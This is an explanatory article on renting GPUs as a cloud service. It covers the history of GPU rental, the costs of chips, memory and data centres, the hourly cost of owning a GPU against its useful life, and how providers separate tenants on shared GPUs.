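# GPU-as-a-Service: The Cost and Security of Cloud Computing for AI and Digital Twins

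## What is GPU-as-a-service, and what problem was it meant to solve?

GPU-as-a-service is the rental of graphics processing units (GPUs) in someone else's data centre. The customer uses them over the internet and pays either for the time used or for a fixed term under contract. The provider buys, houses, powers and repairs the machines. A GPU is a processor that does many simple calculations at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw 3D graphics, and people now also use them to train and run AI models and to simulate physical systems. Some of these simulations are part of digital twins, which are computer models updated with live data to match a real machine, building or process.

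GPU-as-a-service appeared in 2009 and 2010 because GPUs were expensive, they needed a suitable room and someone who knew how to run them, and many people wanted one for only part of the day.

### What a GPU does faster

An ordinary computer does most of its work on a central processing unit (CPU), which has a small number of powerful cores. Much of the chip's area goes to memory caches and control circuits that help it finish one sequence of instructions, or thread, as quickly as possible. A GPU has far more cores, but simpler ones. According to the *Introduction* to NVIDIA's programming guide for its own GPUs, a CPU can run a few tens of threads in parallel, and a GPU can run thousands. Each GPU thread is slower than a CPU thread, so a GPU is faster only when a job splits into thousands of pieces that do not have to wait for one another.

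Matrix multiplication is a job of this kind. A matrix is a grid of numbers. Each entry in the answer is calculated by multiplying a row of the first matrix by a column of the second, pair by pair, and adding up the results. If the rows and columns are N numbers long, one entry takes N multiplications and N − 1 additions. The answer has N² entries, so the whole job takes N² × (2N − 1) operations, or about 137 billion for two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices. None of the roughly 17 million entries in that answer depends on any other, so a processor with many cores can work on thousands of them at the same time.

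Ansari and Ansari (2025), in *Accelerating Matrix Multiplication*, timed this calculation on a gaming laptop. A single CPU thread took 393 seconds, all eight CPU cores took 30 seconds, and the laptop's entry-level GPU took 0.66 seconds, including the time to copy the numbers to the GPU and back. With grids of 128 by 128, the GPU was only about eight times faster than the single thread, a difference too small to notice because the single thread took only about two thousandths of a second.

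These figures probably overstate the GPU's advantage, because the CPU was running a plain textbook routine. Serious numerical work uses libraries tuned for each type of chip. *High Performance Matrix Multiplication* (Davis, 2025) compared tuned CPU and GPU libraries on a server with an older data-centre GPU, and found the GPU about five times faster for grids of 10,000 by 10,000. That comparison leaves out the copying time, which favours the GPU. But the GPU library was slower than the CPU library on grids of up to 4,000 by 4,000, and the timings suggest that every run included a fixed start-up delay. If so, the chip itself was more than five times faster on the larger grids. Ansari and Ansari warn that claims of 100-fold or 1,000-fold speedups often come from comparing tuned GPU code with untuned code on a single CPU thread. A fivefold speedup is still worth paying for, because it cuts a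 week's computation to less than a day and a half.

Much of the arithmetic in AI, physical simulation and 3D rendering has this form. In rendering, a scene is a long list of points, and the program turns or moves it by multiplying the coordinates of every point by the same small matrix. A physical simulation typically divides an object, or a volume of air or water, into small cells and calculates how pressure, heat or stress in each cell changes from one instant to the next. Together, the equations for all the cells often form a very large matrix problem.

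AI is the most extreme case. A neural network stores what it has learned as grids of numbers called weights, and each layer multiplies the incoming data by its own grids. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of *How To Scale Your Model* (Jacob Austin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025), describes a deep learning model as "effectively a bunch of matrix multiplications". Passing B items of data, each D numbers long, through a layer with D by F weights takes about 2 × B × D × F operations. For 1,024 items and a layer of 8,192 by 8,192 weights, that is 137 billion operations, the same as in the laptop test. NVIDIA's H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, has a peak rate of about 989 trillion operations a second at the lower numerical precision that AI uses, so the arithmetic for that layer would take about a seventh of a millisecond. A large model has many layers, and training passes data through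 them repeatedly.

### Renting one from a cloud

The same chip suits a film studio, an engineering firm and an AI company, so one owner can buy a large stock of GPUs and rent them to all three. This is a form of cloud computing. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), published by the US standards agency, defines it as on-demand network access to "a shared pool of configurable computing resources". The customer can take resources from the pool and return them quickly, with little effort and little contact with the provider.

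A customer whose work runs on this shared infrastructure is called a tenant. Two tenants may share only a building and a network, or they may share a server or even a single GPU. Providers usually charge by the GPU-hour, which is one GPU rented for one hour. A job that occupies eight GPUs for three hours uses 24 GPU-hours.

GPU rental began only after GPUs could do more than graphics. NVIDIA dates that change to 2006, when it introduced CUDA, a software platform that let programmers run any kind of calculation on its GPUs without using graphics commands. The first rental offers followed about three years later.

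On 11 August 2009, Penguin Computing, a San Francisco company that built clusters of Linux servers, announced a service that included GPUs. Its press release, *“Penguin on Demand” Extends Cloud Computing* (2009), offered researchers and engineers time on a cluster with NVIDIA's Tesla GPUs, "without the expense and effort required to acquire HPC clusters" (HPC is high-performance computing). The Register's *Penguin puts Linux supercomputer in sky* (2009) reports that customers got whole physical machines in a single location, placed their jobs in a queue and collected the results afterwards. Penguin's chief executive, Charles Wuischpard, told the reporter that budget, floor space or electrical power held most of the company's customers back, but he would not give a price for the service.

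Customers probably could not yet rent a GPU from Penguin in August 2009. That November, the company again announced that it was adding GPU machines, as insideHPC reported in *Penguin Puts GPUs In On Demand Offering* (2009). Months later, a user of NVIDIA's developer forum wrote in the thread *CUDA on demand offerings* that Penguin was still working with NVIDIA to provide access. By then, the same user had successfully run test programs on GPUs from Sabalcore, a smaller firm. August 2009 is therefore the date of the first clearly documented commercial offer, and early 2010 is the safer date for a rental that a customer had tried.

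That thread also shows why people wanted the service. The user who started it was an outside consultant whose clients kept GPU machines for the consultant's occasional tests. The clients usually had nobody who knew how to administer the machines, which sat idle much of the time, and a typical machine with several GPUs cost around $10,000. Rental prices varied widely. Another user put Sabalcore's rate at $1.60 an hour, while a competitor, ZetaExpress, charged two cents a second, or $72 an hour. At those rates, $10,000 would have bought 6,250 hours from Sabalcore or about 139 from ZetaExpress.

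Larger companies then began renting out GPUs. On 26 July 2010 PEER 1 Hosting, a Canadian web-hosting company, announced what it called the "first large-scale" hosted GPU cloud, aimed mainly at 3D rendering. It charged by the GPU, according to insideHPC's *NVIDIA based cloud service offers GPUs for rent* (2010). Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), launched its own GPU service on 15 November. The chip company NVIDIA called this a first "ever" in *GPU Supercomputing Now Available On Demand From Amazon Web Services* (2010), but it was a first only for Amazon's own cloud.

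Amazon's entry mattered more than the earlier ones because it put GPUs in a general cloud that many businesses already used. Amazon's press release, *Amazon Web Services Announces Amazon Cluster GPU Instances* (2010), said that high cost and unusual infrastructure had kept GPUs "out of reach" for many organisations, and that customers could now have them with "no upfront investment or long-term commitment". The launch post, AWS's *New EC2 Instance Type*, gave the price as $2.10 an hour for a machine with two GPUs, or $1.05 per GPU-hour.

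The business grew slowly at first. Amazon did not release another machine aimed at GPU computing until 2016, when TOP500 (2016) called the original chips "now-ancient".

Two kinds of company now dominate the GPU rental market. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are hyperscalers, the largest general cloud companies, which rent out GPUs alongside storage, databases and dozens of other services. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are newer companies whose main business is renting out GPUs. According to ITPro's *GPU-as-a-service*, a 2026 guide for corporate buyers, neoclouds account for much of the market, and data-centre operators and hardware makers also offer the service. The guide puts the price of an H100 GPU at $2 to $10 an hour to rent and tens of thousands of dollars to buy.

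### Digital twins and the two doubts of 2019

People use the term "digital twin" loosely. In *Digital Twin*, a 2019 survey of research, Fuller, Fan and colleagues tried to define it by how data moves between a physical object and its digital counterpart. An engineer's computer drawing of a waterworks pump, for example, is a digital model because no data passes automatically between the two. If a bearing wears out, the drawing stays the same until somebody edits it. If sensors on the pump automatically send readings that update the model, it is a digital shadow. It becomes a digital twin only when data also flows back automatically, so that a change in the model, such as a lower speed setting, changes the pump. The model doesn't have to look like the pump, and Fuller and colleagues listed the idea that a twin must be an exact 3D replica as a common misconception.

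By this standard, much of the literature misuses the term "digital twin", and a table in the survey compares the level of integration each publication claimed with the level it reached. But the strict definition did not become standard. Several of the older definitions that Fuller and colleagues quote, including one from NASA in 2012, do not require a return link. In the same year as the survey, Rasheed, San and Kvamsdal (2019), in another paper called *Digital Twin*, defined the term as "an adaptive model of a complex physical system" and described weather forecasting as its most mature example, although a forecast cannot act on the weather. Henneking, Camier and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time Bayesian inference at extreme scale*, apply the term to a tsunami warning system for the Cascadia subduction zone, off the Pacific coast of North America, although the system cannot act on the fault.

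The looser usage is harmless as long as the reader checks which way the data flows, which matters a good deal for security. An intruder who breaks into a one-way system can steal or falsify data about a machine, but in a two-way system the intruder may be able to operate the machine.

Digital twins need GPUs because many of them run physical simulations, AI models or both. Fuller and colleagues therefore counted computing infrastructure among the main obstacles to the technology. GPUs that could run machine-learning algorithms cost "anything from $1,000 to $10,000", they wrote, and users also had to keep the surrounding hardware and software up to date. They saw GPUs "as a service" as the way to overcome this obstacle and named Amazon, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA as suppliers. But they noted that high cost was still a problem, and that anyone who used the cloud for data analytics or digital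 twins still faced the challenge of making sure that it "offers robust security".

The passage gives no source for its price range and no rental price to compare with it, and it is unclear whether the remaining high cost is that of renting or owning. It also doesn't specify which security failure customers should fear, which might be a leak to another tenant, an outside attack or a provider reading their data. The price range is out of date, since an H100 costs well above the top of it. Higher purchase prices make renting look more attractive than it did in 2019, but only if rents have not risen along with them and a manufacturer can safely give a cloud provider its factory data and perhaps some control over its machines.

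## Why do high-performance GPUs cost so much to buy and run?

Data-centre GPUs are expensive mainly because demand exceeds supply and buyers have few alternatives to NVIDIA. Manufacturing accounts for a fairly small part of the price. The buyer also needs a server, a network, a building and a power supply, and has to recover the cost of all this before newer chips make the old ones uncompetitive.

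### What goes into the chip

In *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*, the research group Epoch AI estimated the manufacturing cost of the B200, a GPU from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. The total breaks down roughly as follows.

| Part of the B200 | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | $2,900 |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 |
| Parts lost when packaging fails | $1,000 |
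| Processor dies | $900 |
| Power delivery, circuit board, assembly and testing | $500 |

The dies are the pieces of silicon that do the calculations. TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes them on 12-inch wafers. Epoch AI puts the price at $17,000 per wafer. A B200 contains two dies of about 800 square millimetres. Roughly 65 dies of that size fit on a wafer, and if 60% of them work, each good die costs about $435.

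High-bandwidth memory (HBM) costs three times as much as the dies. The B200 has 192 gigabytes of it, at about $15 a gigabyte. HBM is a form of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, with the chips stacked in layers beside the processor. Without that short distance, a GPU that performs trillions of operations a second would spend much of its time waiting for data.

Packaging uses tiny silicon bridges to join the dies and the memory stacks on a single base. If a package fails its test, the manufacturer cannot recover the parts inside. Epoch AI assumes that between 65% and 95% of packages work. At 80%, the manufacturer uses $4,750 worth of dies and memory for each good B200 instead of $3,800, so failures add $950 to the cost.

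NVIDIA and its suppliers do not publish these manufacturing costs, so the estimate is uncertain. Epoch AI's range for packaging losses alone is $420 to $1,700. Epoch AI gives the reported selling price as $30,000 to $40,000, so manufacturing accounts for between a sixth and about a fifth of the price by this estimate. The estimate would have to be far too low for manufacturing to make up most of the price.

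Most of the rest is NVIDIA's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of producing what it sold. NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* gives a gross margin of 75.0% on revenue of $96.2 billion for the three months to July 2026. Research and development, which Epoch AI's estimate leaves out, explains little of the gap, because all of NVIDIA's operating expenses, research included, came to less than 9% of revenue. About two-thirds of revenue was operating profit. The gross margin was still 74.8% in the next quarter.

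NVIDIA can charge this much because TSMC cannot make enough chips to meet demand, according to the Bloomberg report *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (Ford and King, 2026). Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta are designing their own chips but still depend on NVIDIA for their new data centres.

### The server and the building

A GPU also needs CPUs, ordinary memory, storage, network cards, power supplies and cooling. NVIDIA and its partners sell these together, either as a server with eight GPUs or as a rack, a cabinet in which dozens of GPUs work as one machine. Large buyers negotiate their own prices, so the published figures are estimates and are often out of date. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* puts the price of an eight-GPU DGX H200 server, which uses chips from the generation before Blackwell, at about $450,000. It also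 estimates that an American data centre would pay just over $5.6 billion for nearly 2,200 NVIDIA racks, or about $2.55 million each.

| Purchase | Published estimate | Per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| One B200 GPU | $30,000–40,000 | $30,000–40,000 |
| DGX H200 server, 8 GPUs | $450,000 | $56,000 |
| GB200 NVL72 rack, 72 GPUs | $2.55 million | $35,000 |

The rack looks cheaper per GPU than the older server, probably because the rack estimate is for a bulk order and the server price is for a single machine. A university or engineering firm that wants eight GPUs would likely pay closer to the server price.

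Newer systems will cost more. In its July-quarter commentary, NVIDIA said that each generation of its equipment at a planned Ohio site could amount to about 1.5 million GPUs and $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue. That is $100,000 to $133,000 per GPU, presumably including the networking and other equipment NVIDIA sells with it. This is a projection rather than a 2026 price, since the first data centres there should be ready in NVIDIA's 2029 fiscal year. Those GPUs should also do far more work per hour than a B200.

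Housing GPUs in a data centre adds substantially to their cost. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical cost of a large AI data centre at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else, including land, construction and electrical equipment. That is about 47 cents in other costs for every dollar of hardware. A later Epoch AI estimate, listed in *The finances of AI*, is lower, at $38 billion for a typical one-gigawatt site.

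The investment firm Bernstein reached a similar split. Mechanical and electrical systems make up nearly a third of the total cost, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. Generators and turbines account for about 6%, transformers for 5%, backup power supplies for 4% and cooling for 4%. The switches that connect the servers account for about 3%, and network cards and copper cabling add a few per cent more.

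A small buyer needs a suitable room, though not a new data centre. The DGX H200 draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, about as much as four electric kettles boiling continuously, and nearly all of that turns into heat. An ordinary office lacks the wiring and ventilation for it.

### Electricity and cooling

Compared with the hardware, electricity costs less than many people expect. Epoch AI modelled the yearly cost of a one-gigawatt data centre owned by a US hyperscaler, assuming an electricity price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and an average load of 71% of capacity. The model also assumes a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.14, meaning that for every kilowatt-hour the computing equipment uses, the site uses another 0.14 for cooling, lighting and electrical losses.

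These assumptions give an electricity bill of about $590 million a year. Operating costs, which also include staff, maintenance and taxes, total $0.9 billion. The full yearly cost is about $8.5 billion when Epoch AI includes the purchase of the servers and the building, spread over their lifetimes. Electricity is about 7% of that total, and servers are 60%.

At full load, each GPU in a DGX H200 accounts for about 1.3 kilowatts. Running it continuously for a year, including cooling and electrical losses, takes about 12,700 kilowatt-hours and costs roughly $1,060 at the same prices. Even if electricity cost three times as much, the bill would be much smaller than the GPU's yearly loss in value.

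Power is a bigger problem when the owner cannot get enough of it. NVIDIA told investors in August 2026 that securing land, power and buildings had become "the next critical phase" of building AI infrastructure. It agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of obligations related to the Ohio site, and its guarantees to AI cloud companies cover up to another $3.5 billion of data-centre leases. NVIDIA would probably not take on these risks if its customers could easily find sites with enough power for their GPUs.

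### Why memory became more expensive in 2026

Each generation of GPU has needed more memory. NVIDIA's H100 has 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the H200 has 141 and the B200 has 192. The B300 has 288, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*. Across chips designed by NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon, Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of component costs in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. Most of that increase came before the price rises of 2026.

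Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's DRAM. In November 2025 the market research firm Counterpoint warned that they would struggle to meet demand because NVIDIA had begun using LPDDR, a low-power memory common in smartphones, in its AI servers. The change made NVIDIA as large a customer as a major phone maker. Counterpoint expected server-memory prices to double by the end of 2026, as reported in BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia shift to smartphone style memory could double server memory prices* (2025).

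The shortage did arrive. TweakTown reported that DRAM contract prices would probably rise by 13–18% in the third quarter of 2026. Micron forecast a gross margin of about 86% for a single quarter, according to Moomoo's *Micron Q3 FY2026 earnings conference call*. That is higher than NVIDIA's. Customers also agreed to unusually strict take-or-pay contracts, under which they owe money whether or not they take the chips. S&P Global (2026) reports that Micron had signed long-term agreements worth at least $100 billion in enforceable revenue, which customers had backed with about $18 billion in cash deposits.

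NVIDIA's promised purchases from suppliers rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter, mainly for memory, and then to $390 billion by November, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. These contracts protect NVIDIA against running out of memory, but smaller buyers that can't sign them may have to wait longer or pay more.

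Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, told investors that the company expected tight memory supply to continue beyond 2027, according to Platform Aeronaut's *MU 3Q26 transcript*. New memory factories are complex and take a long time to build.

Higher component prices are already raising hyperscalers' spending. Microsoft's plan to spend $190 billion on equipment and buildings in its 2026 financial year included about $25 billion to cover these increases, according to Epoch AI's *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs*, and Meta raised its spending range by $10 billion, citing the same cause.

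On 22 August 2026, Ford and King reported that some of NVIDIA's largest customers had been told prices would rise by more than 15% "in many cases". The rises would apply to servers shipped in early 2027, including those with Grace Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin chips, and would depend on chip generation and memory size. The notices came from the contract manufacturers that build servers for companies such as Microsoft, Google and Oracle, although other outlets reported that NVIDIA was raising its prices. The reporters relied on anonymous sources. NVIDIA did not respond to the reporters, and Reuters could not immediately verify the story, as The Standard's *Nvidia customers notified about AI related price hikes above 15pc* noted.

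Later evidence makes the report credible. Days afterwards, NVIDIA forecast that its gross margin would fall from 75% to about 71.5% by the January quarter, a drop that Morningstar's *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate* attributes to the sharp rise in memory prices. Liu found in *Why GPU Server Prices Are Unpredictable* that shortages of memory and other components had quickly pushed up NVIDIA server prices, and that many cloud providers had raised their own prices as a result. In November, Shilov (2026) reported in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that rising costs had led NVIDIA to revise its pricing for fiscal 2028, which starts in early 2027. This evidence fits the report's direction and timing, but the 15% figure still rests on the unnamed sources.

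A 15% rise would add about $380,000 to the price of a $2.55 million rack, or $5,300 per GPU. Epoch AI estimates that all the HBM in a B200 costs $2,900, so more expensive HBM is probably not the only cause. The racks also contain a lot of ordinary memory, and newer GPUs carry more HBM. Margins also affect the price, because a company that wants to keep a 75% gross margin has to charge $4 more for every extra dollar of cost. NVIDIA forecasts a lower margin, which suggests that it is not passing on its costs at that rate.

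### What an hour of ownership costs

To compare owning with renting, a buyer needs to turn the purchase price into a cost per hour. The calculation is:

Cost per useful hour = (yearly depreciation + financing + running costs) ÷ (8,760 × utilisation)

Depreciation is the value the equipment loses each year. Utilisation is the share of the year's 8,760 hours in which the GPU does useful work.

As a rough illustration, a GPU that costs $40,000 installed, including its share of the server, and is worth nothing after five years loses $8,000 in value each year. If it also costs $5,000 a year to run, electricity would be about a fifth of that, and the rest would cover space, cooling equipment, repairs and staff time. This example ignores financing, and many small buyers would pay more than $40,000 at late-2026 prices.

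The GPU then costs $13,000 a year, or about $1.48 an hour if it is in use all the time. If it is in use half the time, the owner pays almost the same total for half as many hours, so each useful hour costs $2.97. An engineering firm that uses it 40 hours a week gets 2,080 hours a year, at $6.25 each.

The formula slightly overstates the cost of idle time, because an idle GPU uses less electricity. Even if it used none, the saving at half use would be only about 12 cents per useful hour. Most of the cost is fixed once the buyer has paid for the machine, so utilisation often matters more than a discount on the hardware. A 20% discount on this GPU would save 18 cents an hour at full use, while a fall in utilisation from 100% to 80% would add 37 cents per useful hour.

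Financing adds a smaller but still significant amount. A buyer who borrows has to pay interest, and a buyer who uses their own cash gives up whatever it could have earned elsewhere. The usual way to include this is a capital recovery factor, the yearly payment on a loan as a fraction of the sum borrowed:

r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the yearly interest rate and n is the number of years. Epoch AI's data-centre model uses a factor of 0.24 for servers and network equipment, equivalent to a five-year loan at about 6.4%. The payment on $40,000 is then $9,600 a year. This replaces the $8,000 of depreciation because it covers both repayment and interest. The cost rises to $1.67 an hour at full use and $3.33 at half use.

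A riskier borrower would pay more. At 12% interest, the yearly payment would be about $11,100, and the hourly cost at full use would be $1.84. Large, established companies can usually borrow at lower interest rates than new ones, so two owners of identical GPUs can have different hourly costs even if they keep them equally busy.

### Do GPUs last three years or six?

The five-year life in this example is an assumption, and people disagree strongly about the right number. Most of the disagreement is about economic life, meaning how long a GPU earns more than it costs to keep running. This period can end while the GPU still works perfectly well.

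In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused large technology companies of overstating their profits by spreading the cost of AI hardware over too many years. He argued that the equipment has a product cycle of two to three years, while the companies typically assumed five or six. Assuming a longer life lowers the cost recorded in each year's accounts but does not change how much cash a company has spent.

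The companies also disagree about how long servers last. In early 2025, Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened the assumed life of most of its servers to five and a half years.

In Epoch AI's model, a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $13 billion a year if the computing equipment lasts three years, and $7 billion if it lasts seven. For the single $40,000 GPU, the cost per useful hour changes as follows, with interest at 6.4% where financing is included.

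| Useful life | Full use, no financing | Half use, no financing | Full use, with financing | Half use, with financing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $2.85 | $5.71 | $3.08 | $6.15 |
| 3 years | $2.09 | $4.19 | $2.29 | $4.58 |
| 5 years | $1.48 | $2.97 | $1.67 | $3.33 |
| 6 years | $1.33 | $2.66 | $1.51 | $3.02 |

The case for a short GPU life rests on how fast new chips improve. Venkat Somala of Epoch AI found in August 2026 that the average performance per inflation-adjusted dollar spent on AI chips had grown by about 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, the same money buys 3.3 times as much performance after three years and about 11 times as much after six. *Rearchitecting the Datacenter Lifecycle for AI*, by Stojkovic, Zhang and colleagues, also lists frequent upgrades among the reasons AI data centres are so expensive.

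Faster new models could shorten the useful life of the $40,000 GPU. Suppose a new GPU always costs $13,000 a year to own and run, but each year's model does 49% more work than the last. After about 2.4 years, a new GPU would do 2.6 times as much work as the old one, so its owner could charge $5,000 for the old GPU's yearly work and still cover all costs. If competition pushed prices down to that level, the old GPU would earn only enough to cover its running costs, and its owner would gain nothing by keeping it on.

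Defenders of a longer life can reply that switching off a GPU does not save its owner much of the $5,000. Someone who owns the building has already paid for it, and may save little more than the electricity, which was about $1,060 a year in the earlier calculation. In that case, the old GPU is worth running until a new one does about 12 times as much work. At an improvement of 49% a year, that takes a little over six years. The same rate of progress can therefore support either side's estimate of a GPU's useful life, depending on which costs the owner can avoid.

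When new GPUs are scarce, however, customers will keep paying well for old ones, so rental prices for older models are useful evidence of how long GPUs last. Higher prices for new servers also help old GPUs keep their value, but only slightly. In the example, raising the price of a new GPU by 15% postpones the 2.4-year date by less than three months.

A shortage of power, by contrast, gives owners a reason to replace GPUs sooner. If a data centre has no spare electricity, the owner has to remove old GPUs to install new ones, so keeping an old GPU means giving up the extra profit a new one could make. A cloud company with a full building might therefore replace a GPU after three or four years, even though a university with spare power would run it for seven.

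An owner with cheap electricity, spare space and enough less demanding work for older chips can reasonably assume that GPUs will stay useful for six years. That assumption is risky for a company that has borrowed to buy its GPUs and rents the building that houses them, because its loan payments and rent stay the same even if the price of computing falls. Such a company would be safer planning on three years.

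## How does a cloud provider share out its GPUs?

An idle GPU costs a cloud provider nearly as much as a busy one, so the provider tries to keep its GPUs busy by renting them to many customers. It can rent out a whole server, a single GPU or part of a GPU. Renting smaller units leaves less capacity idle, but customers then share more hardware and software. One customer's program can slow down or crash another's, and a flaw in the separation between them can expose data.

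### From the order to a running program

Customers usually choose from a menu of GPU packages. Cisco (2025) describes one that it offers with the software company Rafay, for organisations that want to run their own GPU cloud. The sizes are eight GPUs, one GPU and about a seventh of a GPU. In Cisco's example, a data scientist chooses a package for running an AI model on an H100. The software reserves a slice of the GPU, starts the program, gives that user sole access and ends the rental after 48 hours.

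A scheduler decides which server will do the work. Many providers use Kubernetes, an open-source system for running programs across large numbers of servers. Kubernetes normally assigns whole GPUs, so a program that needs a tenth of a GPU occupies all of it, according to Google Cloud's *About GPU sharing strategies in GKE*. If no suitable server is free, Google's Kubernetes service tries to add one.

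The next step depends on what the customer ordered. For a whole server, the provider checks the firmware (the built-in software that starts the hardware), connects the machine to the customer's private network and installs an operating system. Many customers instead rent a virtual machine, a software-made computer with its own operating system. A program called a hypervisor runs virtual machines and can keep several isolated from one another on one server. A container is a lighter option than a virtual machine because it is a packaged program that uses the operating system of the machine it runs on, so it can start without waiting for an operating system to load.

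The operating system also needs a driver, the software that passes work to the GPU. Once the driver has loaded, the customer's program copies its data into GPU memory, sends the GPU a stream of small routines to run, and copies the results back.

When the customer leaves, the provider has to clear the machine. NVIDIA's *Tenant Lifecycle Cleanup* sets out a procedure for whole servers, which goes roughly as follows:

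1. Restart the server from a clean system image and move it off the customer's network.
2. Check that it started with the expected firmware and software, if the provider has turned this check on.
3. Erase the drives, and confirm that the firmware will overwrite the main memory.
4. Clear the customer's settings from the high-speed network.
5. Restart the server, compare its parts with the inventory, and return it to the pool.

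If the drives do not erase properly, the server stays out of the pool. The procedure has no separate step for GPU memory, although NVIDIA's *Key Capabilities* lists it among what the same software erases between tenants. A customer with sensitive data should ask the provider how and when it erases GPU memory.

### Whole servers and whole GPUs

A customer rents a bare-metal server whole, with no hypervisor between the customer's operating system and the hardware. No other tenant uses the server's processors, memory or driver. Tenants still share the building, the network and usually the main storage.

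Bare metal also gives a malicious customer enough control to try to alter the firmware before the next customer arrives, or to change network settings to reach other servers. NVIDIA's software therefore locks the firmware settings during the rental. NVIDIA also designed the network card to run the network rules on a separate processor, so that the customer's programs cannot change them.

NVIDIA's *Workload Isolation* rates bare metal as the best way to separate customers on a single server, and the most expensive. The provider has to prepare and clean an entire machine for each customer, and the customer pays for all its GPUs even if some are idle. NVIDIA expects virtual machines to meet most needs at a lower cost.

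With passthrough, the hypervisor gives one virtual machine sole use of a whole GPU, so up to eight customers could share an eight-GPU server. Each has its own operating system, driver and GPU, but they share the server's CPUs, its memory chips and the hypervisor. A GPU can read and write main memory without going through the CPU, so without restrictions it could reach another customer's data. Red Hat's *Designing multitenant GPU infrastructure* explains that a hardware unit called the IOMMU prevents this by limiting each GPU to the memory of its own virtual machine.

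The IOMMU alone does not control the direct links between GPUs, so the provider must also divide those links by tenant. NVIDIA still recommends one tenant per server where possible, for security and because the GPUs then work together more efficiently.

Passthrough reduces speed only slightly. Akash Network, which runs a computing marketplace, cites measurements of 96% to 100% of bare-metal performance when the provider sets up passthrough well. The figure comes from an article that argues for bare metal, which makes it more believable. According to NVIDIA's *Performance Requirements*, giving each virtual machine a whole GPU will be the main arrangement in most cases.

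### Taking turns on one GPU

Many programs cannot keep a whole GPU busy. NVIDIA's *Maximize AI Infrastructure Throughput by Consolidating Underutilized GPU Workloads* reports that small supporting AI models, such as speech recognition models, often use less than 10% of a GPU's computing power. One solution is to let several virtual machines take turns using the same GPU.

NVIDIA's virtual GPUs let several virtual machines share one GPU. Each virtual machine has a fixed part of the GPU's memory reserved for it, but only one can use the processor cores at a time. Each virtual machine has its own driver, and another NVIDIA program on the host manages the sharing.

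The provider chooses how to divide a GPU's time among virtual machines. NVIDIA's *Changing Scheduling Behavior for Time-Sliced vGPUs and MIG-Backed, Time-Sliced vGPUs* describes three policies. If three virtual machines of equal size fill one GPU, "fixed share" gives each a third of the time, even when the other two are off. "Equal share" divides the time equally among the machines that are running. "Best effort", the default, also lets a busy machine use time the others aren't using. The first two policies give steadier performance, with turns of about two milliseconds, or one millisecond if eight or more virtual GPUs share the GPU.

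Delays of two milliseconds add up. In *Berth*, Khodabandehlou, Alizadeh and colleagues (2026) ran an image-recognition service and an AI training job as two ordinary programs on one GPU. Each recognition request had 15 milliseconds to finish. The service finished 97.3% of requests on time when it had the GPU to itself, but only 64.9% when it took turns with the training job.

A recognition request consists of many short routines with gaps between them. The training job almost always had work waiting, so it could take over the GPU in any of those gaps and keep it for a full turn. Switching between programs was not the main cause of the delay, since each switch took only about 0.2 milliseconds.

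Khodabandehlou and colleagues wrote a program that holds back the training job while a request is running. With this program, an average of 95.8% of requests finished on time across 31 test set-ups, compared with 97.9% when the services ran alone. The method needs one operator to start every program on the GPU, so it is probably more useful to a company sharing GPUs among its own teams than to a public cloud.

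NVIDIA's descriptions of how well virtual GPUs separate tenants seem to conflict. *Overview* says time-sliced virtual GPUs have "strong hardware memory and fault isolation", while *Performance Requirements* calls time-slicing the "least secure model" of four. Both can be true if even the least secure model isolates tenants fairly well. But a customer who reads only *Overview* would not learn that NVIDIA considers the other three models more secure.

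### Cutting a GPU into slices

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) is a feature of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs that divides the chip into as many as seven parts, which run at the same time so that users don't have to take turns. According to NVIDIA's (2025) user guide, the hardware has eight slices of memory and seven slices of processor cores, which the provider combines into a few standard sizes. Each part has its own cores, memory and share of the cache (a small, fast store on the chip), and its own path connecting them. A program that overloads its own cache or memory connection should therefore not affect its neighbours' cache or memory.

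The standard sizes waste some of the hardware. In *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading*, Schieffer, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured an H100 with 96 gigabytes of memory and 132 groups of cores. The smallest part has 16 groups and 11 gigabytes. Seven of these use 112 groups, leaving 15% of the cores and about 17.5 gigabytes of memory unused. Two larger parts of 60 groups each leave 9% of the cores and only 1.5 gigabytes of memory unused.

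The separation is also incomplete. All the parts share one power supply, and Schieffer and colleagues found that jobs in different parts affected one another when the GPU slowed down to stay within its power limit. *An Online Fragmentation-Aware Scheduler for Managing GPU-Sharing Workloads on Multi-Instance GPUs* (2025) adds that programs can compete for the connection to the rest of the server and for the hardware that translates memory addresses.

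Tenants also cannot borrow an idle neighbour's cores, and the provider cannot resize a slice while a program is using it. The position of each slice matters too, so a GPU can have four free slices in a row and still be unable to fit a request for four. *An Online Fragmentation-Aware GPU Scheduler for Multi-Tenant MIG-based Clouds* (2025) points out that moving jobs to make room is risky in a public cloud, because the provider knows little about what a customer's program is doing or how long it will run.

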